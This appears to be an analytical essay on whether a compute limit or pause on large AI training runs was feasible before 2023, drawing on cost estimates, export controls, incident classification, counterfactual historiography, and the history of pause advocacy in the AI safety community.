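*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) gives the best cost estimates. It puts GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The paper also estimates how fast chip performance per dollar improves. Working backwards from GPT-4 at that rate gives less than $10,000 for a run the size of AlphaGo Fan in 2015, and about $1 million for one the size of AlphaGo Zero in 2019. The rate leaves out some one-off gains from chips that calculate with less precision, so both figures could be ten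 times too low, but a good university could still have afforded the 2015 run.

A regulator in 2015 would have had almost no unusually large training runs to regulate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) date the first such runs by big companies to the end of that year, though they acknowledge that they first separated large models from ordinary ones by intuition and justified the line afterwards. DeepMind would have exceeded the compute limit within months, since AlphaGo Lee, published in January 2016, used about five times as much compute as AlphaGo Fan.

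By 2019, some AI training runs were large enough to restrict. DeepMind had trained the first two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, and alexlyzhov (2021) calculated in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, AlphaStar, used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters of chips. Inspectors could have found these clusters, and there were few of them in 2019. But outsiders knew only what developers chose to publish about the runs inside. A government could have asked for more information, and technically, a registry begun in 2019 could well have been working by 2022.

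The largest training runs of the time were for game-playing systems, and this limit would not have affected language models until GPT-3, which used about one and a half times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using roughly eight times PaLM's compute, but the public did not learn of the model until the following March. The largest training run publicly known in October 2022 was therefore not the largest that had been completed. If a government had used published papers to set a compute limit that month, a company would already have exceeded it.

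In March 2023, so few companies could afford a training run on GPT-4's scale that officials could have contacted each of them directly. A year later, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed only one model confirmed to have used more training compute than GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra. Many competitors kept their figures secret, so other models may also have exceeded GPT-4's compute. Barnett and Scher (2025) thought other governments could probably detect training on many thousands of chips easily.

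The main obstacle to a binding American limit on training runs in March 2023 was that no agency had clear authority to license them. A limit would have required a new law or a bold reading of an existing one. Simple tools such as chip invoices, electricity bills and sworn statements from executives might have been enough to verify a six-month pause by a few American companies. China and the United States could not have verified each other's compliance with a worldwide limit that spring, because nobody had developed the means to do so.

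### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued rules that required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules defined those chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips, and covered Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for large training runs. The department relied on export powers that Congress had granted earlier, and it could regulate exports of chips made in Taiwan because their makers used American technology.

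The US Commerce Department's October 2022 controls on chip exports to China are strong evidence against the claim that compute was impossible to restrict before ChatGPT. The department used an existing law to restrict a physical product that it could define numerically and that only a few companies sold. The first version of the rule had a gap. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a chip that exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the rule, and the department took a year to respond with a fix. Any argument that training could have been limited earlier should allow for a similar year of corrections.

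But the controls, which were aimed at a rival, did not restrict domestic firms. Nvidia could still sell OpenAI as many chips as it wished, and no American laboratory had to report a training run. Export law gave the department power over shipments to Shanghai but not over sales between Californian companies. The controls also limited the sale of chips rather than their use, so a company that already owned enough chips could train any model it wanted.

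The controls' effect on China is also hard to measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. Effective controls could explain that gap, but Chinese chipmakers might have been far behind without them. Only a comparison with the chipmakers' progress before 2022 could separate the two explanations.

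A later episode shows that export powers, though aimed at foreigners, can also stop an American company from serving Americans. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore worldwide access to the public one until 1 July. This is weak evidence about what was possible in 2022, because the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, Anthropic disputed it, and it concerned access to finished models. I doubt that a court in 2022 would have let officials stretch the same powers to cover training.

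### Cheaper training

The main technical objection to any compute limit is that training keeps getting cheaper. More developers can reach a fixed limit every year, and matching the capability of a model above it takes less and less compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with 94 more that had probably exceeded that threshold. Such lists are less complete for smaller training runs. Epoch AI warns that, for thresholds well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times as high as its projections.

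If we apply Cottier and colleagues' rate of hardware improvement to GPT-4's $40 million, the same training run would have cost roughly $21 million in March 2025 and $15 million in March 2026, assuming that only chips improved. If better methods had also halved the compute needed every year, which is an assumption for illustration, training a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost about $2 million by March 2026. At the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. This is the best-known real case, and it is roughly in line with the estimate.

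Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that one would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. A limit that rose with the largest runs would therefore have constrained only a few rich companies.

The objection to a fixed limit is stronger the longer the limit was meant to last. Under the two assumptions together, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen from $40 million to about $24 million during a six-month pause in 2023, which was still too expensive for nearly everyone. Over ten years, the same rate of decline would have made the limit ineffective. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. That might work for a while, but each revision would extend the limit to smaller training runs, which are harder to detect.

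The critic also has to defend the assumption that costs would have fallen as they did even with the limit in place. Some of the cheaper methods may have come from experience with larger models, which the limit would have prevented.

### Sorting incidents by whether anyone could have stopped them

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, has asked a similar question about real cases. He took the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 to develop rules for classifying incidents and had the other 1,400 classified. He then dropped 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

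Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed beforehand, which included his own judgement on hard cases. A stop counted as available if somebody could have activated it by pressing a switch or using a legal power. If a stop was possible but absent, the coders recorded whether technology or legal authority was missing.

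| Code | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | A stop was available and somebody used it | 238 |
| F2 | A stop was available but nobody used it | 342 |
| F3 | A stop was possible but absent | 633 |
| F4 | No stop was feasible even in principle | 0 |

In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of these, a stop was available but went unused, and in the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Of those 632, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked technology. But technology was the more common gap for physical harms, where only 20% of the gaps were legal, and for systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, where 14% were.

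The 80% figure needs some care, because a database of incidents will contain few harms that somebody prevented. The split between legal and technical gaps is even less reliable. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models had agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. He also told them to count harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Perez calculates that the legal share would fall from 80% to between 68% and 77% if he reversed the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. But the models had already applied the rule in many other cases, so a different view of deepfakes could change the result much more. When he re-examined 24 of the harder incidents on which both models agreed, he changed five.

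The most misleading number for a historian is Perez's zero, which means that no stop would have broken a law of logic or nature, not that somebody could have stopped every one of these systems at the time. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and the driver died. Perez files this under "possible but absent", although by his own account the technology to stop the car in time did not yet exist. His category therefore includes technology that nobody had developed as well as switches that nobody had fitted.

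It can be just as hard to tell whether legal authority was "unused" or "absent". American courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions for years despite evidence of racial bias. Perez counts this as a case of missing legal authority. But Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to the program and allowed judges to keep using it with some cautions, so one could equally say that the court had the power to stop its use in Wisconsin and chose not to.

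Perez studied systems already in use, so his percentages don't measure how often a limit on training would have been possible. His categories are still useful here. In March 2023, a binding limit on large training runs was "possible but absent", and both the legal authority and most of the tools for it were missing.

### Tools from the wrong year

The typical error in this kind of test is to credit the past with tools or knowledge that came later. To detect it, a researcher can list every tool, organisation, figure and law that the claim relies on, along with the date each first existed and the date outsiders could have known about it. The researcher can then cross out everything later than the antecedent and check whether the claim still holds.

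PauseAI's point about ASML, for example, holds for 2023 but not for 2015. Manufacturers began using ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to print commercial chips only around 2018 and 2019, so regulators did not have this bottleneck to use in 2015.

Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI compiled their lists of models years after many of the training runs, with searches in some fifteen languages besides English, and the lists kept changing. Depending on the passage, their pages from 2024 give the number of models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 as two, five or eleven. Officials in 2020 lacked even these inconsistent counts, so a researcher testing the claim that regulators could have seen the big runs coming has to rely instead on whatever was in print at the time.

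Published estimates could be badly wrong. Sevilla and colleagues recount that a 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Suppose a regulator in 2018 had extrapolated from AlphaGo Zero at that rate to write a law covering only the very largest training runs of March 2023. The threshold would have been around 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and the law would have covered no training runs. Using later data, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that training compute for large models doubled about every ten months.

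The two dates also help reveal the opposite error, overlooking tools that already existed. One such tool, in use before 2023, was an order to delete a trained model. In May 2021, according to Perez, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had built from the faces of users who had not properly consented. The commission had no reliable way to verify the deletion, so it settled for a statement that the company swore under penalty of perjury.

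## Reconstructing what people at the time believed and considered

A measure can be possible for years without anybody proposing it. The village council could have bought a flood gauge in 1975, but perhaps the councillors spent that whole year debating drainage and nobody suggested a gauge. Historians disagree about whether such a measure counts as a missed chance.

### Which alternatives count

The best-known rule comes from the historian Niall Ferguson, who would treat an alternative as plausible only if written evidence from the time shows that people actually considered it. He wanted to see the past as the people living in it saw it, without knowing what would happen. By this rule, the siren counts only if it appears in the minutes, a letter or some other record from 1975.

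Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, political scientists who study the short periods in which institutions can change course, are stricter than Ferguson. Levy quotes them as accepting only policy options that were available, considered by the relevant actors, and narrowly defeated. A siren proposal that lost by five votes to none would meet Ferguson's test but not theirs.

Lebow objects that Ferguson's rule excludes the accidents that often change history. In 1572 the duke of Alba, who commanded the Spanish army in the Netherlands, fell ill, and his inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem. The son rejected the town's offer to surrender on terms, which prolonged the Dutch revolt. We can easily imagine the duke staying healthy, but the rule excludes that alternative because his health was not a policy option anyone considered in 1572. The rule also excludes impulses and oversights,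 and it favours people who kept records and felt safe enough to write down what they thought.

Ferguson did not always follow his own rule. He argued that a stronger Germany might have averted the First World War, basing this on General Ludendorff's 1913 plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Lebow replies that the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan, and that Ferguson himself called the extra spending politically impossible. Ludendorff had certainly considered the plan, but he couldn't adopt it by himself, so a researcher who applies the rule has to say whose consideration counts.

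Paul Schroeder, who thought the First World War was unavoidable, examines the alternatives that people considered at the time as well as those they failed to see or take seriously. He asks what else they could have done in the circumstances and what would probably have followed.

These rules suit different purposes. Anyone who claims a near miss should meet Capoccia and Kelemen's standard, because a near miss requires that someone came close to adopting the measure. Ferguson's rule keeps researchers from crediting people in the past with ideas that came later, but it also means that a measure nobody thought of can never be a missed chance, however cheap and obvious it was. Schroeder's approach is the best place to start, because the researcher lists every option that was open and then finds out what people at the time thought of each one.

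### Why people passed an option over

The next step is to ask why people neglected the option. According to Levy, imagining that they chose it is a minimal rewrite of history if they overlooked it by accident, but not if they had a reason to pass it over. He treats an erratic leader's unexplained whim like an accident.

Suppose the maker of the flood gauge mailed a catalogue to every council, and the village's copy fell behind a radiator. A historian can imagine the clerk finding it while keeping everything else the same. But if the clerk read the catalogue and calculated that a gauge would cost half the year's budget, a second copy would have made no difference.

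A mistaken reason still counts as a reason, but it matters how easily somebody could have corrected it. If the councillors were wrong about the law, one telephone call to the county might have corrected them, or every lawyer in the region might have shared their mistake.

Levy also explains the test with game theory, which models how people choose when the result depends on what others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Imagining that someone took an option they avoided because others would respond badly is not a minimal rewrite. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and Levy allows a historian to imagine that people had reached a different one.

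For example, suppose that ten researchers all want to call for a pause in AI development, but each fears looking like a crank and will speak up only if she expects at least five of the other nine to do so. They will all stay silent if they expect silence and all speak if they expect support, so either expectation would prove correct. A single dinner where most of them learned each other's views could therefore be enough to get all ten to speak. It would not have that effect if they were silent because they thought a pause would do harm.

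### Memory after the event

People who were there can often tell a historian what they thought, but their memories change once they know the outcome. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published an early and famous demonstration of this in 1975. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of one of the trips, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. After the trip, without having warned the students, they asked them to recall those estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and to say which events they thought had happened.

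About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Of those questioned three to six months later, 84% showed hindsight bias. The students had little reason to flatter themselves, whereas someone recalling in 2026 what they expected of AI in 2014 has had twelve years to forget and may have a reputation to protect.

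Lebow and Philip Tetlock tried to counteract this bias in an experiment with foreign policy experts. They asked one group how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group answered after reading about three moments at which the crisis might have turned out differently, and a third also read arguments that each alternative was plausible. The more of this material the experts had read, the less inevitable they judged the crisis's course.

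This treatment uses one bias to counter another. Lebow mentions an earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues in which people read imagined accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy. They rated those futures as more likely than did people who hadn't read the accounts, even when the experimenters told everyone the accounts were hypothetical.

Reading old documents is a safer remedy, provided that one reads them in order:

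1. Note when the author wrote each document, when other people could first read it, and when the author last changed it.
2. Read the documents from the earliest to the latest. After each one, write down what a well-informed reader would have expected to happen next, and only then open the following one.
3. Keep later recollections separate. They are useful for finding documents, but they can't replace them.
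4. Search for the words that people used at the time. In 2010 someone who wanted to stop AI development might have written about "relinquishment", "moratoria" or "arms control" and never used the word "pause".

### Did anyone call for a pause before 2022?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, claims that AI safety researchers were almost fully united behind one strategy for about the field's first twenty years, until 2022. They would try to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, and would not try to coordinate a pause. Apart from his own posts, the closest thing he could find to an earlier case for a pause was a 2013 essay. He asked other forum members for counterexamples and admitted that he didn't fully trust his searches.

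The claim is easier to test if we separate considering a pause from advocating one. The record contains more consideration than one might expect.

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that humanity should give up developing some dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. Joy did not belong to the small AI safety community, but his article was famous, so people in that community almost certainly knew of the idea.

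By 2010 people had discussed the matter in at least one military academy. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in a footnote to a paper of that year that he had talked with cadets and staff at West Point about whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI. They agreed that it would not, because then a foreign power would be more likely to get there first. In April 2011 Shulman (2011), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, asked whether international agreements could regulate an AI arms race, and discussed the barriers to them. (The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and was at the centre of the early field.)

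The 2013 essay that Wei Dai found is Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, now on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Tomasik listed ways to avoid a race between governments, such as better treaties and better verification. He thought everyone would benefit if AI development went more slowly, and that a country would lose little by delaying while most research was public. But he suspected money for research like MIRI's would do more good. He mentioned a moratorium only in passing, as something governments might impose on private developers once they recognised the problem.

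Tomasik's page also shows why a researcher should note three dates. He first wrote it on 5 December 2013 and last updated it on 29 February 2016. The current text discusses Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, so he must have written part of the essay after 2013. The remark about moratoria could date from any time between the first version and the last update, unless an archived copy shows when it was written.

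Tomasik also quoted people who had already rejected restraint. John McGinnis, a law professor, thought a global agreement to give up or regulate AI-driven weapons would face the same insurmountable obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that no international institution could verify such an agreement. Ted Greenwood had concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could develop at the time.

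### The exchange of September 2021

The clearest evidence from inside the field is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat that MIRI held in early September 2021 and published that November. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that humans can. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the field's most influential writers, answered questions from invited guests. The guests all appear as "Anonymous", so readers can't tell whether one person or several asked about stopping AI.

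When a guest asked whether the outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, Yudkowsky said technical. He wrote that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. A guest replied that this sounded like a coordination failure, since humanity could not agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down all progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do this.

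A guest then asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public so afraid of AI research that every project became difficult. Yudkowsky replied that this might delay AI by three months and lose a great deal of goodwill, or perhaps delay it by two years, but "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" He also feared that officials would use public fear to argue for building their own AGI first.

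A guest objected that a lack of public support had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the public's reaction in that case had been crude, blocked good uses along with bad ones, and driven the science into other countries. He wrote that he didn't want to dismiss the whole strategy but couldn't see how it would lead to victory.

This is a record of people considering restraint and of an influential man rejecting it and explaining why. MIRI's list of its conversations from late 2021 includes another such discussion from that autumn, in which Yudkowsky and two others discussed how the United States and China might coordinate.

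The transcript can establish only what Yudkowsky believed in 2021, so a reader in 2026 should take care not to judge his answers by later events. His prediction about officials may look wise today, and his confidence that governments couldn't stop anyone may look hasty, but both impressions depend on things he could not have known at the time.

### What changed in 2022

In April 2022 a forum user called lc argued in *What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like* that people who feared AI should work on stopping or delaying it. Katja Grace, who worked at AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, made the case at much greater length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She published it on 22 December, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT and three months before the pause letter.

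Grace wrote that people who worried about extinction from AI had historically "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing it down. People who dismiss an idea have considered it at least briefly, whereas those who ignore it may never have considered it at all. Her examples were mostly of dismissal. The usual response in her circles was "of course not", and then people avoided thinking about it further.

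Grace thought researchers were applying a double standard, because they were ready to try designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness but considered it delusional to think they could coordinate large numbers of people. Her first guess about whether slowing AI was wise was a strong "probably", not a certainty, and she wanted people to think properly before ruling out so many possible actions.

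Grace also said that related ideas had received serious attention under other names. People had discussed shifting effort from dangerous research to safer research, and coordinating a slowdown at some later point, for example when a company was about to deploy a dangerous system. She thought work on slowing AI down now was missing. This considerably narrows Wei Dai's claim, because the field had thought about a future slowdown but had hardly ever proposed starting one.

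### Why so few people proposed it

Members of the forum where Wei Dai made his claim suggested several explanations. We can compare each with documents from the time.

One explanation is that people did not see compute as a bottleneck. If a clever programmer could build AGI on ordinary machines, a government that wanted to prevent it would have to police every computer in the country. Some evidence supports this explanation. In the *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky expected the ability to build AGI to spread to home hobbyists and others within a few years. The preface quotes his colleague Nate Soares, who did not think that human-level intelligence would need as much compute as the brain uses.

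But Yudkowsky's fictional world shows that he could imagine a halt that worked by controlling computers. He rejected it because he thought no real society would agree to it. The explanation also becomes weaker over time. The belief was reasonable in 2005, but it needed a better defence by 2019, because the largest training runs had become rare and expensive enough for a government to watch.

Another explanation is that people expected a sudden takeoff, in which AI would go from modest to superhuman abilities within perhaps days or months. The public would then not have several years to talk to impressive AI systems, become worried and demand a pause. Early publications contain this assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, and assumes that this AI would be powerful enough to transform the world. In *Superintelligence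 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, a contributor noted that many of Bostrom's proposals for collaboration depended on AI progress being easy. For instance, a secretive international project makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental slog.

People expected a sudden takeoff, which explains why nobody planned to pause at the last moment but not why nobody proposed stopping early. Someone who expects no warning before a disaster has, if anything, a stronger reason to stop well in advance.

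The best-documented explanation is that people feared drawing attention to AI. A friend warned Tomasik that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it seriously and start racing sooner. Tomasik considered this at some length and concluded that the danger was probably small, partly because popular films had already made powerful AI familiar. Yudkowsky was more worried, and in 2021 he doubted that it was wise to invite more attention from national security officials.

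### The people who held other beliefs

Wei Dai's claim also poses a problem for these explanations. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to improve gradually, and according to a participant in the forum discussion, he did not share the assumptions about compute or secrecy either. During the 2010s, more and more people in the field came to hold similar views, including safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, but they did not campaign for a pause before 2022 either.

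This shows that people could stay silent without holding those beliefs. The beliefs may still have influenced the people who did hold them, because two groups can reach the same position for different reasons. In the village, one councillor may oppose the siren because of his hotel and another because he thinks rivers never flood twice.

Grace collected reasons not to slow AI down that would have appealed to people who expected gradual progress. Some argued that fast progress now would make later progress smoother, and that this mattered more than having extra years. Others thought safety research was most useful shortly before dangerous AI arrived, so the best plan was to get close to that point and then stop. She also repeated the blogger Scott Alexander's arguments that a slowdown would mostly hold back the most careful companies, and that campaigning for one would alienate AI developers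 who were friends of the safety community.

These reasons could explain why people like Christiano did not call for a pause, but Grace doesn't say who held which. To confirm the explanation, a historian would have to find one of these reasons in something Christiano or a colleague wrote before 2022.

Grace also suspected that people tended to treat a partial effect as no effect, counting a delay as zero if it could not last for ever and a regulation as worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She conceded that this diagnosis might be unfair, but it fits Yudkowsky's question about the purpose of a delay rather well. A two-year delay is worth little only if one is already fairly sure that nobody will use it to make progress on safety.

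### Which finding fits

The measure considered here is a public campaign for a coordinated pause, led by AI safety researchers sometime before 2022. Whether governments or companies would have listened is a separate question.

"Considered and rejected" is the category that fits, although most of the rejections on record from before 2021 are short. Chalmers gave the matter a footnote, and Tomasik gave moratoria half a sentence. Schroeder's phrase about options that people failed to consider seriously describes these years best. "Possible, but nobody thought of it" does not fit, because people had written about relinquishment, arms control and moratoria since at least 2000. A narrow defeat does not fit either, because nobody has produced a document in which an organisation in the field came close to launching such a campaign and then decided against it.

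The choice of rule therefore affects which alternatives a historian may discuss. Ferguson would allow a campaign for a pause in September 2021, since people in the transcript were considering something very close to it. Capoccia and Kelemen would exclude it in every year, while Schroeder would always allow it.

A campaign in 2015 would not be a minimal rewrite by Levy's test. The people likely to lead it stayed silent because they thought that a pause would fail, that it would provoke governments, or that their own research was a better use of their time. To imagine them campaigning, we have to change their beliefs about how AI would arrive and how governments would respond, some of which they had held for more than a decade.

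The argument for a smaller rewrite depends on how far people stayed silent because others did. Grace agreed with lc that there had been something close to a taboo on the subject. She also reported that when she argued about it with people in person, they seemed to move towards her view. She had been having these conversations for many months, so most of them must have taken place before ChatGPT was released, and its release can't have caused all of the change. But she was judging her own persuasiveness, and Yudkowsky's widely read post of April 2022, which said the field was likely to fail, may also have made people readier to listen.

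In his 2021 preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky credited a colleague, Andrew Critch, with reminding him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling. If most of the silence came from such gloom, a few respected people might have ended it by speaking up in 2018. The evidence suggests that some of the silence did, but doesn't show how much.

Someone in the forum discussion asked what coordinating a pause could have meant before there was an AI race. One reply was that researchers could have prepared for a pause. They could have said publicly that their technical work might fail, discouraged plans to build a world-changing AI without other people's consent, and gathered money and allies for a later campaign. Another participant fairly answered that Bostrom, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had done some of this. Preparation would have been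 a smaller change to history than a campaign, because a researcher could have supported it while still hoping that a pause would be unnecessary.

### How far forum posts can speak for a field

Most of this evidence comes from a few websites where a fairly small group of people wrote long posts for one another. Grace warned that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community, and that things might differ in Washington or in other conversations in her own city. The 2021 transcript has similar limits. MIRI chose the guests, removed some passages and decided what to publish. Yudkowsky was also more pessimistic than many of his colleagues, and the guests who disagreed with him may have been closer to the typical view.

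Finding nothing in the archives is still evidence, but its strength depends on what one is looking for. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding any given old post. If five posts had called for a pause, the chance of missing them all would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If only one had, the chance of missing it would be 50%. Failed searches like Wei Dai's are therefore good evidence that there was no large movement for a pause, but poor evidence that nobody ever proposed one. This calculation assumes that the search misses each post independently of the others. If all five posts used the word "relinquishment", someone searching for "pause" could easily miss them all.

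People may also have kept their views to themselves. One critic later accused AI safety advocates of privately wanting AGI development to stop but publicly asking for less, because they thought a halt was infeasible and feared that nobody would take them seriously. In the forum discussion, one participant recalled believing since the early 1990s that no usefully long pause was feasible, and assumed that plenty of others had thought the same. This may well be true, but the memory goes back some thirty years, and the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study had trouble remembering their own predictions accurately after only a few months.

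Private records from the time are much better evidence. A lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015, about half a year before they founded the company. Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which no search of the forums would have found, shows that a future head of a leading laboratory had considered the question seven years before Grace's essay, and that his answer became part of his case for building AI himself.

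## Judging whether the measure was politically feasible

In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that stopping AI was "almost definitely not" possible. This shows what he believed, but not whether he was right. His claim is also hard to assess because he didn't say who would try to stop it. A government that can license data centres has a very different chance of success from a private individual. Philosophers who study political feasibility therefore start with a particular person or body and ask what would happen if they acted.

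### Two tests

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions and outcomes in a historical context. They propose two tests, which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes in full. Only slightly reworded, they are:

1. The yes-or-no test: it is feasible for agent X to bring about outcome O by a certain action in context Z only if X's doing so is compatible with every hard constraint.
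2. The test of degree: it is more feasible for X to bring about outcome O₁ than for Y to bring about outcome O₂ when, given the soft constraints, X is more likely to succeed if X tries than Y is if Y tries.

X and Y can be the same agent, so the second test can also compare two measures open to one government.

Hard constraints are limits set by logic, the meaning of our concepts and the laws of nature. In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) counts economic, institutional and cultural circumstances as soft constraints, along with other people's motivation but not the agent's own.

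The yes-or-no test excludes very little. It rules out preventing the Second World War by killing Hitler, since nobody today can do that, but nearly every law, treaty or pause proposed for AI passes. For much the same reason, Perez found no AI incident that was impossible to stop "even in principle". The test's "only if" also makes it a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so passing it does not show that a measure was feasible.

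The answer can also depend on the date. For example, a government could have had the chip registry by March 2023 only if it had started years earlier.

### Sixty per cent and six per cent

Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood had proposed a simpler version in 2007. On their account, an outcome is feasible for someone who would have a reasonable chance of achieving it if he tried. They imagined a father who is too lazy to go to his daughter's hockey game. He almost certainly won't go, but he would get there if he tried, so it would be odd to call his attendance infeasible.

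The example is meant to show that something can be unlikely but still feasible. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood adds that Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu and that he won't do a chicken dance in front of his boss, although both are perfectly feasible.

In the working paper *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, Wiens (2012) objects that this account ignores whatever keeps people from trying. When people call a tax on millionaires politically infeasible, they usually mean that the lawmakers who would have to pass it don't want to. The account starts by supposing that those lawmakers try, so it assumes this obstacle away.

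How feasible a law looks depends heavily on whether we count the chance that anyone proposes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one minister can propose a law requiring a licence for large training runs. There is a 10% chance that she proposes it and, if she does, a 60% chance that it passes. The overall chance of a law is then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. Out of a hundred ministers in her position, we would expect ninety to propose nothing, four to propose the law and lose, and six to get it passed.

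One analyst says the law had a 60% chance of passing, and another says 6%. They can both be right, because the first is describing what the minister could have achieved and the second what an observer should have expected. The first figure is the one to use in judging whether to reproach the minister, while someone deciding in advance whether to build a business around the law needed the second.

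Reporting the two parts separately is best, because their product doesn't show why the measure failed. In another country, the minister might be 60% likely to propose the law and parliament only 10% likely to pass it. The product is also 6%, but campaigners should have focused on lobbying the minister in the first country and parliament in the second.

The 60% may also be too high. Suppose the analyst got it from ten countries where ministers proposed such a law, six of them successfully. Those ministers probably counted votes first and went ahead because the count looked good. A minister who held back may have faced a less favorable parliament, so her chance of passing the law could have been well below 60%. The analyst needs to estimate her chance in her actual circumstances, which the record of more promising attempts will tend to overstate.

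### Is unwillingness a kind of infeasibility?

Suppose a governor has a bill on his desk and doesn't want to sign it. Signing is feasible by Brennan and Southwood's test, because he could easily do it if he tried. Holly Lawford-Smith defends this answer on moral grounds. If reluctance made an action infeasible, and nobody has a duty to do what is infeasible, people could escape their duties by being unwilling to fulfill them.

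Wiens replies that we should first work out what feasibility is, and only then ask whether it limits our duties. On his account, a result is feasible if we could attain the resources needed to reach it, and he counts motivation as a resource alongside money, technology and institutions. He also thinks this account fits ordinary speech better. His examples, besides the tax on millionaires, include a Nigerian president who called an African free-trade area infeasible by 2017, and a former Indian civil servant who said it was not feasible for India to do more about climate change than make voluntary cuts.

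The tax and the free-trade area don't count against Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, because in each case a single campaigner or president faced the unwillingness of many other people, which Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also treat as a constraint. The Indian example is a better test, since the speaker was talking about what his own country could do. But he argued that larger cuts would hold back growth. Wiens himself suggests that the verdict depends on India's commitment to growth, and he recommends setting such commitments aside when judging feasibility. Without that commitment, the speaker sounds more like he was refusing to make larger cuts than explaining that India couldn't make them.

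Some people who don't try to do something are unable to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps would save a drowning person if he tried, but has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he can't make himself enter the water. Many people would say that the rescue is infeasible for him, though some philosophers disagree.

A historian can tell whether the governor's case is like the swimmer's by asking whether any ordinary reason would have moved the governor. If he would have signed in return for votes on his budget, he was unwilling. Evidence that he had traded signatures for votes before would support this. Cases like the swimmer's must be rare in politics, because politicians who say "I can't" change their minds fairly often.

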